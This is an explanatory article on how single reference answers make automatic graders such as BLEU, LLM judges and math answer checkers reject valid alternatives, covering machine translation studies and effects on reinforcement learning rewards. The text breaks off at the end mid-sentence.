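# How a single reference answer penalizes other correct answers

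## What a reference answer is and why one is too few

A reference answer is an output stored as correct for a task, which a grader compares with new outputs to mark them. In translation, the reference is usually one professional translation of the sentence. In mathematics, it is the number or formula in the answer key. In programming, a set of tests can serve as the reference. Gupta and Joshi (2026) count test suites as references alongside answer keys in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies on errors in automatic graders. Grading by comparison is popular because it is fast. Developers want a score after every change to their system, and a program can compare thousands of outputs with their references in the time a person needs to read a handful.

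Comparing an output with a single reference is safe when a task has one correct output and people write it in one way. Most tasks have several correct outputs, and those that differ from the reference are called valid alternatives. A grader that measures distance from the reference cannot distinguish differences that make an output worse from those that don't, so it penalizes valid alternatives too.

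Dreyer and Marcu (2012), in *HyTER*, a paper on scoring translations, put the point in terms of sets. If a grader had the set $Y$ of all correct translations of a sentence, it could find the member nearest to an output $x$ and count the edits between the two. A perfect translation would be in the set and need no edits. Real graders have only a few references, a small subset $R$ of $Y$, and so they compute the left side of this inequality in place of the right:

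$$\min_{y \in R} d(x,y) \;\ge\; \min_{y \in Y} d(x,y)$$

Because the references in $R$ are only some of the correct answers, an output's distance to the nearest reference can never be less than its distance to the nearest correct answer. Having too few references can therefore only overstate how much is wrong with an output, and the overstatement is largest for good outputs far from every reference in $R$. Dreyer and Marcu concluded that the translation metrics of their day failed because the reference sets were too small, and that the distance functions were sound.

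Coverage is the share of a task's valid outputs that the references represent. The obvious way to raise it is multi-reference grading, which scores an output against several references for the same task. When coverage is low, a grader makes false rejections, marking valid outputs wrong or scoring them too low. It can also make false acceptances, marking wrong outputs right or scoring them too high, because a wrong output may closely resemble the reference. Much of the literature calls these errors false negatives and false positives. Both come from reference bias, the tendency to let an output's likeness to the reference affect its score more than its quality warrants.

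Even in mathematics, where the answer is a single value, a checker can reject a correct answer because the same value can be written in many ways. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes a probability problem whose reference answer was the fraction 448/15625. A model answered 0.028672, which is the same number, but a rule-based checker rejected it because it required a fraction. *TinyV* (2025) catalogues such mismatches, including f(x)=2x against a reference with a space before the x. Checkers can also accept wrong answers. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) audited four answer checkers for mathematics, one of which allowed a relative difference from the reference of one part in ten thousand. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000, but accepted every such answer when the reference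 was 10,000 or more, such as 10,001 for 10,000.

### How BLEU measures likeness

BLEU (short for "bilingual evaluation understudy"), which Kishore Papineni and colleagues published in 2002 to score machine translation, is the best-known grader of this kind and simple enough to work by hand. It counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, for n from 1 to 4. For each n it computes a precision $p_n$, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in a reference:

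$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{g} \min\left(\text{count of } g \text{ in output},\ \max_j \text{count of } g \text{ in reference } j\right)}{\sum_{g} \text{count of } g \text{ in output}}$$

The minimum in the numerator is the "clipping" rule. Without it, an output of "the" repeated seven times would have perfect word precision against any reference that contains "the", but clipping credits only two of the seven if the reference contains "the" twice.

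BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions and multiplies it by a brevity penalty BP:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad \text{BP} = \min\left(1,\ e^{\,1 - r/c}\right)$$

Here $c$ is the length of the output and $r$ the length of the reference, so an output at least as long as the reference is not penalized. Without the penalty, precision would favour short, safe outputs. If the output is the first four words of a seven-word reference, all four precisions equal 1, and the penalty of $e^{1-7/4}$ lowers the score to 0.47. With several references, an n-gram is credited up to the largest number of times it occurs in any one of them, and $r$ is the length of the reference closest in length to the output.

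Suppose the reference is "The committee postponed the vote until Friday" and two outputs are compared with it, ignoring case and punctuation. "The panel delayed the ballot to Friday" is a valid alternative. "The committee postponed the vote until Monday" gets the day wrong, which is the detail a reader most needs from the sentence. All three sentences have seven words, so the brevity penalty is 1 for both outputs.

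| Output | References | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_3$ | $p_4$ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The panel delayed the ballot to Friday (valid) | one | 3/7 | 0/6 | 0/5 | 0/4 | 0 |
| The committee postponed the vote until Monday (wrong) | one | 6/7 | 5/6 | 4/5 | 3/4 | 0.81 |
| The panel delayed the ballot to Friday (valid) | two | 6/7 | 4/6 | 3/5 | 2/4 | 0.64 |
| The committee postponed the vote until Monday (wrong) | two | 6/7 | 5/6 | 4/5 | 3/4 | 0.81 |

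The valid sentence shares "the", "the" and "Friday" with the single reference, but no pair of neighbouring words, so its two-word precision is zero. BLEU multiplies the precisions together, so the whole score is zero too. Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU for whole test sets, where the counts from many sentences are added before the division and such zeros disappear. People who score single sentences use smoothing, which replaces a zero with a small number. *A Study in Improving BLEU Reference Coverage with Diverse Automatic Paraphrasing* (Bawden, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses exponential smoothing for single sentences. With that smoothing, the valid translation's score rises from 0 to about 0.09, while the wrong translation still scores 0.81.

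The lower half of the table adds a second reference, "The panel delayed the ballot until Friday". The valid sentence now differs from a reference by one harmless word, "to" for "until", but it still scores lower than the wrong one. "Monday" is the last word, so it affects only one four-word run, while "to" is the second-last word and affects two. BLEU doesn't account for how much each word matters to the meaning, so an error at the edge of a sentence lowers the score less than a synonym further in.

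Freely reworded sentences are penalized even more. Bawden and colleagues give the example of the reference "This did not bother anybody" and the adequate translation "Nobody was bothered by this", which share only the word "this".

### How fast the valid set grows

Writing enough references to cover every correct answer is impractical because the number of correct answers multiplies with each choice of wording. Suppose a translator has five independent choices of wording in a sentence, with three acceptable options for each. There are then $3^5 = 243$ valid translations, and four references, more than most test sets have, cover 1.6% of them. Covering half would take 122 references. With ten such choices, there are 59,049 valid translations, and four references cover less than 0.01%.

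BLEU gives credit for partial matches, so counting whole sentences slightly understates how well a few references work. Three references that each stick to one option throughout contain all the acceptable words between them, so any of the 243 sentences would get a perfect $p_1$. But a valid sentence that mixes options from different references contains word pairs and triples that no reference has, so it loses credit on longer runs. Extra references therefore cover the acceptable words quickly but their combinations only slowly.

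Dreyer and Marcu measured how many valid translations real sentences have. They built a tool in which an annotator types the equivalents of a short phrase once ("prime minister", "premier", "head of government") and then reuses the set inside larger phrases, so a network of modest size can encode an enormous number of complete translations. Annotators applied it to 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences with an average length of 24 words, which took two to two and a half hours per sentence. The median number of translations in one annotator's network ranged from about 100,000, when native speakers of Chinese worked from the original, to 7.8 billion, when native speakers of English worked from a good translation and could look at three more. Pooling the annotators' networks gave medians from 21 billion to 850 billion, depending on the language and on how finely the pooling mixed the networks.

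Some of the translations counted here are bad. Three English speakers read 1,836 paths from the networks, the ones closest to actual human and machine translations, and 90% were grammatical according to at least one of the three. The networks also missed plenty of valid sentences. Dreyer and Marcu compared the networks with independent professional translations of the same texts. Turning one of these translations into the nearest sentence in its network took edits amounting to 19% of its length for Arabic and 34% for Chinese. About half of the edits were small, such as an optional "the" or "this" for "that". So billions of stored translations still did not include every valid one, and the true number for an ordinary sentence is probably higher than any the annotators produced, even after discounting the bad paths.

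Low coverage penalizes good translators. Dreyer and Marcu scored translations from Arabic on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 100 (worst). Under BLEU with one reference, human translations averaged 59.9, not far from the 69.1 of machine translations that people rated much lower. With three references, the averages were 41.5 and 57.4, so the gap widened from 9 points to 16. Extra references don't always help much, though. Bawden and colleagues found only slight gains even from paraphrases that people had written to be as different as possible.

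### Judges that read for meaning

An alternative to word counting is an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade or compare the outputs of other models. A reference-guided judge sees a reference beside the output, while a reference-free judge sees only the task and the output. Either kind should handle the committee vote example, since a capable model recognizes that a panel delaying a ballot can be the same event and that Monday and Friday are different days.

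That handles synonyms, but it may not handle outputs that are right in a different way, with other advice or another line of proof, because the judge's prompt may still require agreement with the reference. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses two such prompts for choosing the better of two chat answers. RefMatch instructs the judge to match meaning and style and find the output with "closer similarity to the reference". RefEval puts following the user's instruction first, but also instructs the judge to discourage content that "goes beyond what is present in the Reference Output". Under either prompt, an answer could lose marks for including a useful point that the reference lacks. Both prompts still raised the judges' average agreement with human annotators, so a grader can have reference bias and still be an improvement on one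 without a reference.

For factual questions the rule can be stricter. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, describe protocols in which correctness is "defined solely by agreement with the provided reference". The judge receives a question, a reference and a candidate answer, and decides whether the answer matches the reference. To test whether models follow this rule, they replaced the reference with a wrong name or term and asked thirteen models to grade by the new one. On a set of science questions with randomly swapped references, GPT-4o's accuracy under this rule fell from 98.5% to 49.8% because it kept relying on its own knowledge instead of the reference. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

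Lee and colleagues count the departures from the key as failures, which is correct under their protocol. The same habit could help when an answer is a valid alternative, since a judge that trusts its own knowledge may accept a correct answer that the key omits, while a judge that strictly follows the key would reject it. This is a guess, because their experiment has no such cases.

An LLM judge does not always reject fewer correct answers than a simple rule does. On 500 mathematics problems, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* reports that a rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none, while an LLM judge wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168. This result covers one judge on one model's answers, but Gupta and Joshi find the same pattern across their survey. Rule-based checkers err mostly by rejecting correct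 answers, while model-based ones tend to accept wrong ones. They also cite an exception, a trained grader that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

### Wrong measurement and wrong training signal

Xin points out that the same checkers produce both the accuracy figures developers publish for benchmarks and the signal models learn from. A faulty grade causes different problems in each case.

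In measurement, false rejections make a system look worse than it is. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their mathematical meaning and ran the rewrites through the four checkers, so any rejection was provably a mistake. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two configurations of one software library disagreed on 49.9% of them. In one of these configurations, whitespace and punctuation, such as a final full stop, caused 93.0% of the failures. Models do not produce these rewrites at equal rates, so the audit does not show how far off any published score is.

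If a grader rejected the same share of every system's correct answers, the ranking of systems would stay the same. Reference bias makes that unlikely, because some systems write more like the reference than others. Suppose system A answers 80% of questions correctly and the grader rejects 5% of its correct answers, while system B answers 85% correctly in a style less like the reference and the grader rejects 15% of its correct answers. If the grader accepts no wrong answers, A scores 76% and B about 72%, so B ranks below A even though it is more accurate.

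In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. Given a prompt, it defines a probability distribution over possible outputs. Training samples outputs from the policy, gives each a number called the reward, and adjusts the policy to make high-reward outputs more probable. The reward can come from comparing an output with a reference, and *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) even uses BLEU for this.

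A common recipe, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of outputs for one prompt and grades each output against the rest of its group. Output $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

An output's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation (in practice with a tiny constant in the denominator), and the policy moves towards outputs with a positive advantage and away from those with a negative one. Suppose the policy writes four outputs: one that matches the reference, two valid alternatives and one that is wrong. An accurate grader gives the rewards 1, 1, 1, 0, and the advantages are +0.58 for each valid output and −1.73 for the wrong one. A grader that rejects the alternatives gives 1, 0, 0, 0. The match then gets +1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each, so training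 discourages the two valid alternatives as strongly as the wrong output. If all four outputs are valid alternatives and the grader rejects them all, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

The harm depends on whether the grader's errors follow a pattern. Gupta and Joshi show that if a grader errs at random, accepting a wrong output with probability $\rho^+$ and rejecting a valid one with probability $\rho^-$, the difference in expected reward between valid and wrong outputs shrinks by the factor $J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$. If a grader accepts 5% of wrong outputs and rejects 30% of valid ones, the difference falls to 65% of its original size, which mostly just slows learning. Errors caused by a reference are rarely random in this sense, because they depend on how the output is worded, and a policy can learn the wording that the grader accepts.

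Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, introduced such errors on purpose. They trained two language models on sums of decimal numbers, using a grader that had the true answers and that they could corrupt at will. In one run the grader rejected any correct answer that contained the mark that opens a displayed formula in LaTeX, a typesetting language. The models often used this format when the grader was sound. With the corrupted grader, they first stopped using it and then improved as usual, ending at about the same accuracy as with a sound grader. Measured by accuracy, the harm was a delay, but the models had also dropped a valid format only because the grader rejected it. When this happens across the outputs as a whole, it is called narrowing. Narrowing is a fall, through training, in the variety of valid outputs that a policy produces, and a test of accuracy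 cannot detect it.

The recovery may also be partly due to the setting, where one mark was easy to avoid. Gupta and Joshi list a study of false rejections that arose naturally from a rule-based checker. The model finished at 51.82 with those rejections and at 54.46 after the researchers corrected them.

False acceptances near the reference did more harm. In another of Egashira and colleagues' runs, the grader also accepted wrong sums within a set margin of the true answer, much as BLEU gives a higher score to the sentence containing "Monday". By about the fiftieth training step, the grader was accepting nearly every wrong answer. Almost all outputs then earned the same reward, so the policy had little to learn from, and its true accuracy levelled off below that of the run with accurate grading.

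## Machine translation: scoring against one human translation

Researchers first studied reference bias at length in machine translation, because the field adopted BLEU early and came to depend on it. By 2006, research groups were using BLEU scores to choose between systems and tuning their systems to score higher, and conference papers often claimed better translations without including any examples. Most of the studies below date from 2006 to 2020. The systems they tested are obsolete, but developers still score outputs by how closely they match one human translation.

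### Thousands of sentences with one score

Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, in *Re-evaluating the Role of Bleu in Machine Translation Research*, argued in 2006 that a higher BLEU score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation. Their case for "not sufficient" rests on counting. They took a machine translation from a 2005 evaluation with four references, all of which describe how a man named Orejuela stayed calm on his way to a plane bound for Miami. The machine's sentence, with bars added, was:

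appeared calm | when | he was | taken | to the American plane | , | which will | to Miami, Florida.

A bar stands wherever two neighbouring words form a pair that none of the references contains. A matching run of words can never cross a bar, because it would then include the unmatched pair. All the runs that earn credit therefore lie inside the blocks between the bars, and shuffling the blocks loses no credit. A sentence of $k$ words with $b$ matching pairs has $k-1$ neighbouring pairs, of which $k-1-b$ do not match, so it falls into $k-b$ blocks. The number of ways to order them is

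$$(k-b)!$$

With punctuation marks counted as words, this sentence has 18 words and 10 matching pairs, so it splits into 8 blocks that can be arranged in $8! = 40{,}320$ orders. BLEU's formula gives the original order about 0.42, and every reordering scores at least as much, including one that begins "which will he was, when taken appeared calm". Words that match nothing can also be replaced without lowering the score. Callison-Burch and colleagues give the example of replacing "when" and "taken" with "black" and "helicopters".

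Some sentences from the system with the second-highest BLEU score in that evaluation had more than $10^{73}$ orders. The number falls quickly as an output gets closer to a reference. The sentence with the wrong day for the committee's vote shares five of its six word pairs with the reference, so it has two blocks, which can go in only two orders.

Callison-Burch and colleagues called this a theoretical point because they had constructed the variants artificially. Still, it suggests that adding references may have a drawback, since each one adds word sequences that a bad translation can match for credit. If one translator chose "carry" and another chose "take" for the same source word, an output containing both can earn credit for each.

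### Good systems that BLEU ranked low

In 2005 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology compared seven Arabic-to-English systems by BLEU and by human ratings. Raters gave each sentence separate scores from 1 to 5 for fluency and adequacy (how much of the reference's meaning it kept). The system that people ranked first came sixth in BLEU, which is evidence that a system can translate better than others without a higher BLEU score.

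That entry was only partly automatic, because English speakers had chosen among machine translations of the Arabic phrases and edited the result. The other six were statistical systems trained on the same texts, and their developers had tuned most of them to maximize BLEU. In the reference for one sentence, an Iranian named Kharazi "would boycott" a conference after Jordan's king accused Iran of "meddling" in Iraq. The edited entry had "will not attend" and "interfering", and the two raters gave it 5 and 4 for adequacy. The system that came second in BLEU left out that Kharazi was staying away, and the raters gave its sentence 3 and 2. Yet that sentence matched 27 single words and 20 word pairs, while the edited one matched 24 and 19.

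With all seven entries included, BLEU accounted for 14% of the variation in adequacy ratings between entries. Without the edited entry, it accounted for 87%. For fluency, the figures were 0.2% and 74%.

Callison-Burch and colleagues then ran their own French-to-English comparison of Systran, a commercial system that used hand-written rules, and two statistical systems. They chose the weaker statistical system, trained on only one sixty-fourth of the text, because its BLEU score was close to Systran's but still higher. Three judges rated 300 sentences from each system, and they rated Systran far higher than its BLEU score suggested.

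They concluded that BLEU is suitable for evaluating small changes to one system or comparing systems of similar design, but not for comparing systems of different design. This is likely because similar systems depart from the references in similar ways, so reference bias lowers their scores by about the same amount.

### The style of translated text

*BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (Freitag, Grangier and Caswell, 2020) examines the reference translations rather than the metric. It uses data from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), an annual event where teams translate the same texts and people rate the results. In both 2018 and 2019, the English-to-German system that people rated highest did not have the highest automatic score.

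Human translations are a biased sample of the valid ones. Translators tend to keep the order of the source sentence, choose words close to the source's words and simplify, a style linguists call translationese. In one headline from the 2019 test set, the bells of St. Martin's fall silent as churches in Harlem struggle. The German reference also puts the bells first, but an equally good German translation begins with the churches' problems and presents them as the cause of the bells' silence.

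Scoring against an ordinary reference, which follows the source's order, rewards systems that do the same and penalizes a system that writes more natural German. Ordinary references also cover fewer of the valid translations than their number suggests, because they tend to be similar. A second translator is likely to share the first translator's habits.

To get references from elsewhere in the set, Freitag and colleagues asked linguists to paraphrase existing German references without changing the meaning. In a trial on 100 sentences, the linguists changed little and the scores hardly moved. The team then rewrote the instructions to ask for a paraphrase "as much as possible", with synonyms and a new sentence structure. This gave them four references for each of 1,997 sentences: WMT's own, a new professional translation, and a paraphrase of each. Words had moved an average of 5.17 and 5.27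 positions from their places in the English sentence in the two translations, and 6.43 and 6.88 in their paraphrases.

BLEU scores fell sharply, as one would expect when the reference avoids the obvious wording. The best systems scored 42 to 46 (out of 100) against WMT's reference and 13 to 15 against its paraphrase. Agreement with human ratings nevertheless rose. Freitag and colleagues measured it mainly by Kendall's $\tau$, the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Over all 22 systems, $\tau$ between BLEU and the human ratings was 0.72 with WMT's reference and 0.79 with its paraphrase. Ignoring ties, this means BLEU and the human ratings disagreed on the order of about 32 of the 231 system pairs with the original reference and about 24 with the paraphrase. Paraphrasing the new professional translation raised $\tau$ only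 from 0.76 to 0.77. Paraphrasing the reference for the 2018 test set raised it from 0.75 to 0.91.

Metrics that compare meanings gained too. BERTScore and Yisi-1 match words by embeddings, a neural network's numerical representations of words, so a synonym can earn credit. On the 2019 systems, $\tau$ rose from 0.78 to 0.82 for BERTScore and from 0.78 to 0.84 for Yisi-1, so recognizing synonyms had not removed the bias towards the references' style. Only TER, an edit-distance metric, gained nothing from the paraphrase of WMT's reference.

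Many of the 231 pairs are easy, since the weakest and strongest systems were far apart. The seven systems that people rated highest are a harder test:

| System | Human rating (normalized) | BLEU, WMT reference | BLEU, its paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 0.347 | 43.6 | 15.1 |
| Microsoft (sd) | 0.311 | 44.8 | 14.9 |
| Microsoft (dl) | 0.296 | 44.8 | 14.9 |
| MSRA | 0.214 | 46.0 | 14.2 |
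| UCAM | 0.213 | 44.1 | 14.2 |
| NEU | 0.208 | 44.6 | 14.0 |
| MLLP | 0.189 | 42.4 | 13.3 |

With WMT's reference, BLEU ranked 12 of the 21 pairs of systems in the same order as the human raters, reversed eight and tied one. It placed Facebook's system, which people rated highest, sixth of seven. With the paraphrase as the reference, BLEU matched the human order on 19 pairs, reversed none and tied two. Some of the human ratings are nearly equal, so the human order is not reliable for every pair, but those near-ties do not explain Facebook's low BLEU rank with WMT's reference.

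### Which systems gain from a paraphrased reference

Freitag and colleagues expected the bias to hurt systems most if they write natural German, and they tested this on three English-to-German systems. The baseline was trained only on human-translated sentences. The second system added back-translation, in which a machine translates ordinary German text into English and the system trains on the resulting pairs, so its training data includes text originally written in German. The third used automatic post-editing, in which another model rewrites the output to sound more natural.

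| Reference | Baseline | Post-editing | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating (0 to 100) | 84.5 | 86.1 | 87.8 |
| BLEU, WMT reference | 39.4 | 34.6 | 37.9 |
| BLEU, its paraphrase | 12.5 | 12.7 | 12.9 |

People preferred both of the more natural systems to the baseline. Scored against WMT's reference, however, the baseline led back-translation by 1.5 points and post-editing by 4.8. Scoring against the paraphrase reversed this order, matching the human ranking, but each system was only 0.2 points ahead of the next. Gaps that small are weak evidence, and a random ordering of three systems would match the human one a sixth of the time. The stronger result is that the baseline lost its large lead, which the human ratings did not support.

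Freitag and colleagues listed the four-word runs that Facebook's system shared most often with each kind of reference, and the lists suggest why. With the standard references, the most common run was the German for "he said" with its punctuation, which matched 28 times. Such phrases match only if the output places them where the reference does, which happens when both follow the source. With the paraphrased references, the most common runs included "Wheeling, West Virginia" and "7.5 magnitude earthquake", which matched three times each. Matches against a paraphrase are rare, but a larger share of them depends on whether the output has the content right.

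The paraphrases worked better as references even though raters judged them slightly worse as translations. Raters who compared the references with the source gave WMT's own 85.3 out of 100 and its paraphrase 81.8. Freitag and colleagues suspect that raters more readily approve a sentence when its order follows the source, so the gap may partly come from the rating method. Even if the gap is real, the most accurate reference need not be the most useful one to score against.

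If standard references lower the scores of natural text, some good ideas probably looked like failures. Freitag and colleagues ask whether researchers wrongly discarded methods that improved translations. Fourteen years earlier, Callison-Burch and colleagues suggested the same about work on word senses and syntax that had failed to raise BLEU.

### Adding references

Freitag and colleagues replaced the standard reference. Keeping it and adding others did little in their data. WMT's reference and the new translation together gave a $\tau$ of 0.75, no better than the new translation alone. All four references together also gave 0.75, and the two paraphrases together gave 0.79, the same as the better paraphrase alone. As long as one standard reference stays in the set, translations still get credit for the runs of words that reward translationese. Most of the runs that matched a paraphrase had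 already matched a standard reference.

For the standard references, using the more accurate of the two translations for each sentence worked better than using both. Freitag and colleagues chose between them with their ratings, and the resulting single mixed reference gave a $\tau$ of 0.78.

Bawden and colleagues tested scoring against multiple references on a larger scale, with translations from seven languages into English at WMT 2019. Because human-written references are expensive, they generated the extra ones with neural networks. They trained translation-style models on about 20 million English sentences paired with English paraphrases, then used these models to paraphrase the official references.

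The simplest method took the model's most probable paraphrases, which tend to be small variations on each other. For more variety, Bawden and colleagues sorted the training sentences into 256 groups, either by meaning or by grammatical structure, and marked each sentence with a code for its group. At test time they asked the model for paraphrases under its five most probable codes. As a control, they assigned the codes at random, which produced five nearly identical paraphrases. They also tried sampling words at random from the model's more likely choices. Sampling gave the most varied paraphrases of any automatic method but the least faithful. Raters gave sampled paraphrases 85.0 out of 100 for keeping the reference's meaning, against 91.7 for the most probable paraphrases and 95.2 for those written by people.

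Bawden and colleagues then compared BLEU with human ratings in two ways. For whole systems they used Pearson's correlation, which is 1 when scores and ratings rise together in a straight line. For single sentences they used Kendall's $\tau$. The averages over the seven languages were:

| References added to the official one | Whole systems | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.905 | 0.215 |
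| Five, nearly identical | 0.922 | 0.223 |
| Five, most probable | 0.925 | 0.228 |
| Five, varied in structure | 0.925 | 0.228 |
| Five, sampled | 0.929 | 0.232 |
| Aimed at the outputs under test | 0.930 | 0.218 |
| For comparison: the best other metric for each language | 0.985 | 0.333 |

Adding paraphrases as references improved BLEU, and more varied paraphrases helped slightly more, but most of the gain came from the first paraphrase. Even five near-copies gave much of the improvement seen in the best result. Using 10 or 20 paraphrases was no better than using five. For Finnish and Gujarati, the extra references made no significant difference. No version of BLEU came near the best metric for each language, although this comparison slightly favors the other metrics because the best one differs by language.

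Because the automatic paraphrases were imperfect, Bawden and colleagues also tested paraphrases written by people. Two native speakers wrote five for each of 500 references from the German-to-English test, with instructions to make them as different as possible from the reference and from each other. By a measure of word overlap, these were twice as varied as the sampled ones. BLEU's correlation with the ratings rose from 0.895 to 0.948 for whole systems, compared with 0.939 with sampling. For single sentences it rose from 0.026 to 0.063, slightly below the 0.069 with sampling, but these correlations are so low that BLEU barely tracked the ratings.

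To see why the gains stayed slight, Bawden and colleagues took pairs of translations of the same sentence where people preferred one, and counted how often the extra references corrected or spoiled BLEU's choice. The human paraphrases corrected a wrong choice in 8.30% of comparisons and spoiled a right one in 6.46%, a net gain of under two percentage points. Extra references give both valid and bad translations more words to match, a problem Callison-Burch and colleagues had predicted. A word sequence from a valid paraphrase earns credit even when it appears in a wrong translation.

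The remaining row of the table covers paraphrases that Bawden and colleagues tailored to the outputs under test. For each sentence, they took the systems that people had rated in the top half and listed word sequences that appeared in at least 75% of those systems' outputs but not in the reference. For each sequence, they forced the paraphrase model to write a version of the reference that contained it. If most good systems wrote "delayed the vote" where the reference had "postponed the vote", the model would have to produce a paraphrase with "delayed". To avoid simply rewarding the systems that supplied the words, they drew the sequences from a random half of the systems, tested on the other half, and repeated this ten times.

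These paraphrases had about half the lexical variety of the sampled ones and did marginally better for whole systems, but not for single sentences, where a sharp drop for Kazakh pulled the average down. Paraphrasing for variety alone mostly produces valid wordings that no system under test will use, while aimed paraphrases are closer to the systems' outputs. On the 500 German sentences, the aimed paraphrases raised BLEU scores to 56.5, compared with 48.9 for the human ones, but gave a lower correlation, so some of the extra credit probably went to mistakes that many systems shared. The method also requires human ratings of the systems, which reduce the need for BLEU.

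Dreyer and Marcu's networks stored far more translations per sentence, but that had not solved the problem either. Bawden and colleagues report that Marianna Apidianaki and colleagues built such networks automatically in 2018, with mixed results, particularly on strong neural systems.

### Human raters with a reference in hand

Counting words is a crude way to compare two sentences, so many evaluations have relied on human raters, who might be expected to do better. Organizers show the raters an English reference and ask how much of its meaning the machine's output keeps, which avoids the need to hire people who read both languages. The raters in the 2005 Arabic evaluation never consulted the Arabic source text.

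Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, tested whether such raters favour outputs that resemble the reference. They used Chinese news sentences with four professional English translations each, and picked the 100 machine translations whose similarity to the reference varied most across the four. Twenty native English speakers, all translators or language researchers, rated every output from 1 to 5. They were split into four groups of five, and each group saw a different reference. Five more raters, who could read Chinese, compared the outputs with the source.

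One output read "But all this is beyond the control of you." Raters whose reference was "But all this is beyond your control" gave it 3.4 on average. Those who had "But you can't choose that" gave it 2.8, and the other two groups gave it 2.0. One of the lower scores may not be due to bias, because that group's reference, "However, not everything is up to you to decide", is a weaker claim than the Chinese original.

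Fomicheva and Specia measured how well pairs of raters agreed across all the sentences, using a version of Cohen's kappa that counts near misses as partial agreement. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.373 for pairs with the same reference, 0.330 for pairs with different references, and 0.336 for raters who worked from the Chinese source text. The average rating also depended on the group, from 1.98 with one reference to 2.74 with another.

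Fomicheva and Specia's data support a more modest claim than their conclusion that the reference strongly biased the raters. The gap in agreement is consistent but small, and it comes from sentences they chose because the references differed most. The difference in average ratings is larger, but each reference had its own five raters, so the data can't separate the effect of a strict group from that of an unhelpful reference. The averages also did not rise with the reference's similarity to the outputs, since the group with the highest average had the reference least similar to them by BLEU (0.106, against 0.165 for the group with the lowest average). The confidence intervals are narrow partly because Fomicheva and Specia drew pairs repeatedly from the same twenty raters, which does not show how another twenty would have behaved.

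Ma, Graham and colleagues tested the claim again in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2017). In *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020), Toral cites their study as evidence that the bias does not exist, and cites Fomicheva and Specia, along with a 2018 study by Luisa Bentivogli and colleagues, as evidence that it does.

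Toral was interested in WMT 2019, where several German-to-English systems appeared to translate as well as people. The organizers had two human translations of the test set. Raters used one as the reference and scored the other as if it were a system's output. The scores for the best machine translation, from Facebook, did not differ significantly from those for the second human translation. If raters favour translations that resemble the reference, the second translator may have lost marks merely for wording things differently.

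Toral used BLEU to check how similar the three translations were. The machine's output scored 35.9 against the reference and 26.5 against the second human translation. The two human translations scored 21.9 against each other. So the reference was much closer to the machine's output than to the other human translation.

Toral then repeated the comparison without a reference. Two professional translators and one person who knew both languages but was not a translator ranked the three translations of 317 sentences while looking at the German source. The table gives the percentage of sentences on which each evaluator preferred one translation or the other, with ties left out.

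| Comparison | Translator 1 | Translator 2 | Non-translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine against reference | 40 to 39 | 46 to 42 | 59 to 22 |
| Second human against machine | 46 to 34 | 57 to 35 | 19 to 66 |
| Second human against reference | 49 to 35 | 56 to 37 | 30 to 40 |

The translators saw no significant difference between the machine translation and the reference, but they clearly preferred the second human translation to both. WMT's raters had therefore scored the best of the three translations against a weaker one, and the best translation differed from that reference more than the machine's output did. Toral concluded that reference bias seems to have played a role in the claim of parity, and recommended that organizers avoid showing raters a reference.

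The comparison does not isolate the effect of the reference, because WMT had used crowd workers and machine translation researchers, while Toral used translators and gave them more context. The non-translator never saw a translation labelled as the reference and still ranked the machine first and the second human translation last. Raters without a translator's training might therefore have found parity at WMT 2019 even without a reference. With three evaluators and one language pair, the case is good evidence that a reference can be the weaker translation but only suggestive evidence of how it affected the raters.

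### References that the systems have overtaken

Metrics have changed a great deal since 2020, and the strongest are now learned metrics such as xCOMET and MetricX, which are neural networks trained to predict human judgments of translation quality. Other learned metrics, such as CometKiwi, are reference-free and read only the source and the output. Developers increasingly use these in place of metrics that need a reference, although Kim, Park and Kim (2026) write in *REBEAL* that nobody has shown them to be consistently better.

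An experiment by Kim and colleagues gives an idea of how much learned metrics still depend on matching words. They kept the output fixed and replaced its reference with a translation of the same sentence into a third language. The score from chrF, which counts shared runs of characters, fell by 40 points out of 100. The score from MetricX, a learned metric, fell by 0.78 points, compared with 7.11 when the reference was in the right language but came from a neighbouring sentence. Kim and colleagues treat the 0.78-point drop as a failure, because a reference in the wrong language is faulty and should lower the score more. But a metric that barely lowers its score when the reference changes language is also unlikely to penalize a synonym. xCOMET, another learned metric, showed the same pattern less strongly, losing 0.18 with the wrong language and 0.46 with the wrong sentence.

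The references have meanwhile fallen behind. In its most detailed evaluations, WMT has annotators mark every error in a translation by type and severity, and it includes the human reference as if it were another system. Kim and colleagues turned the marks into penalties of 5 points for a major error and 1 for most minor ones, and ranked all entries by their average penalty per segment, which is usually about a sentence. In 2022 and 2023, the reference ranked first in five of six language pairs. The exception was Chinese to English in 2023, where it came twelfth of 16. In 2024, it ranked first in none of the three pairs:

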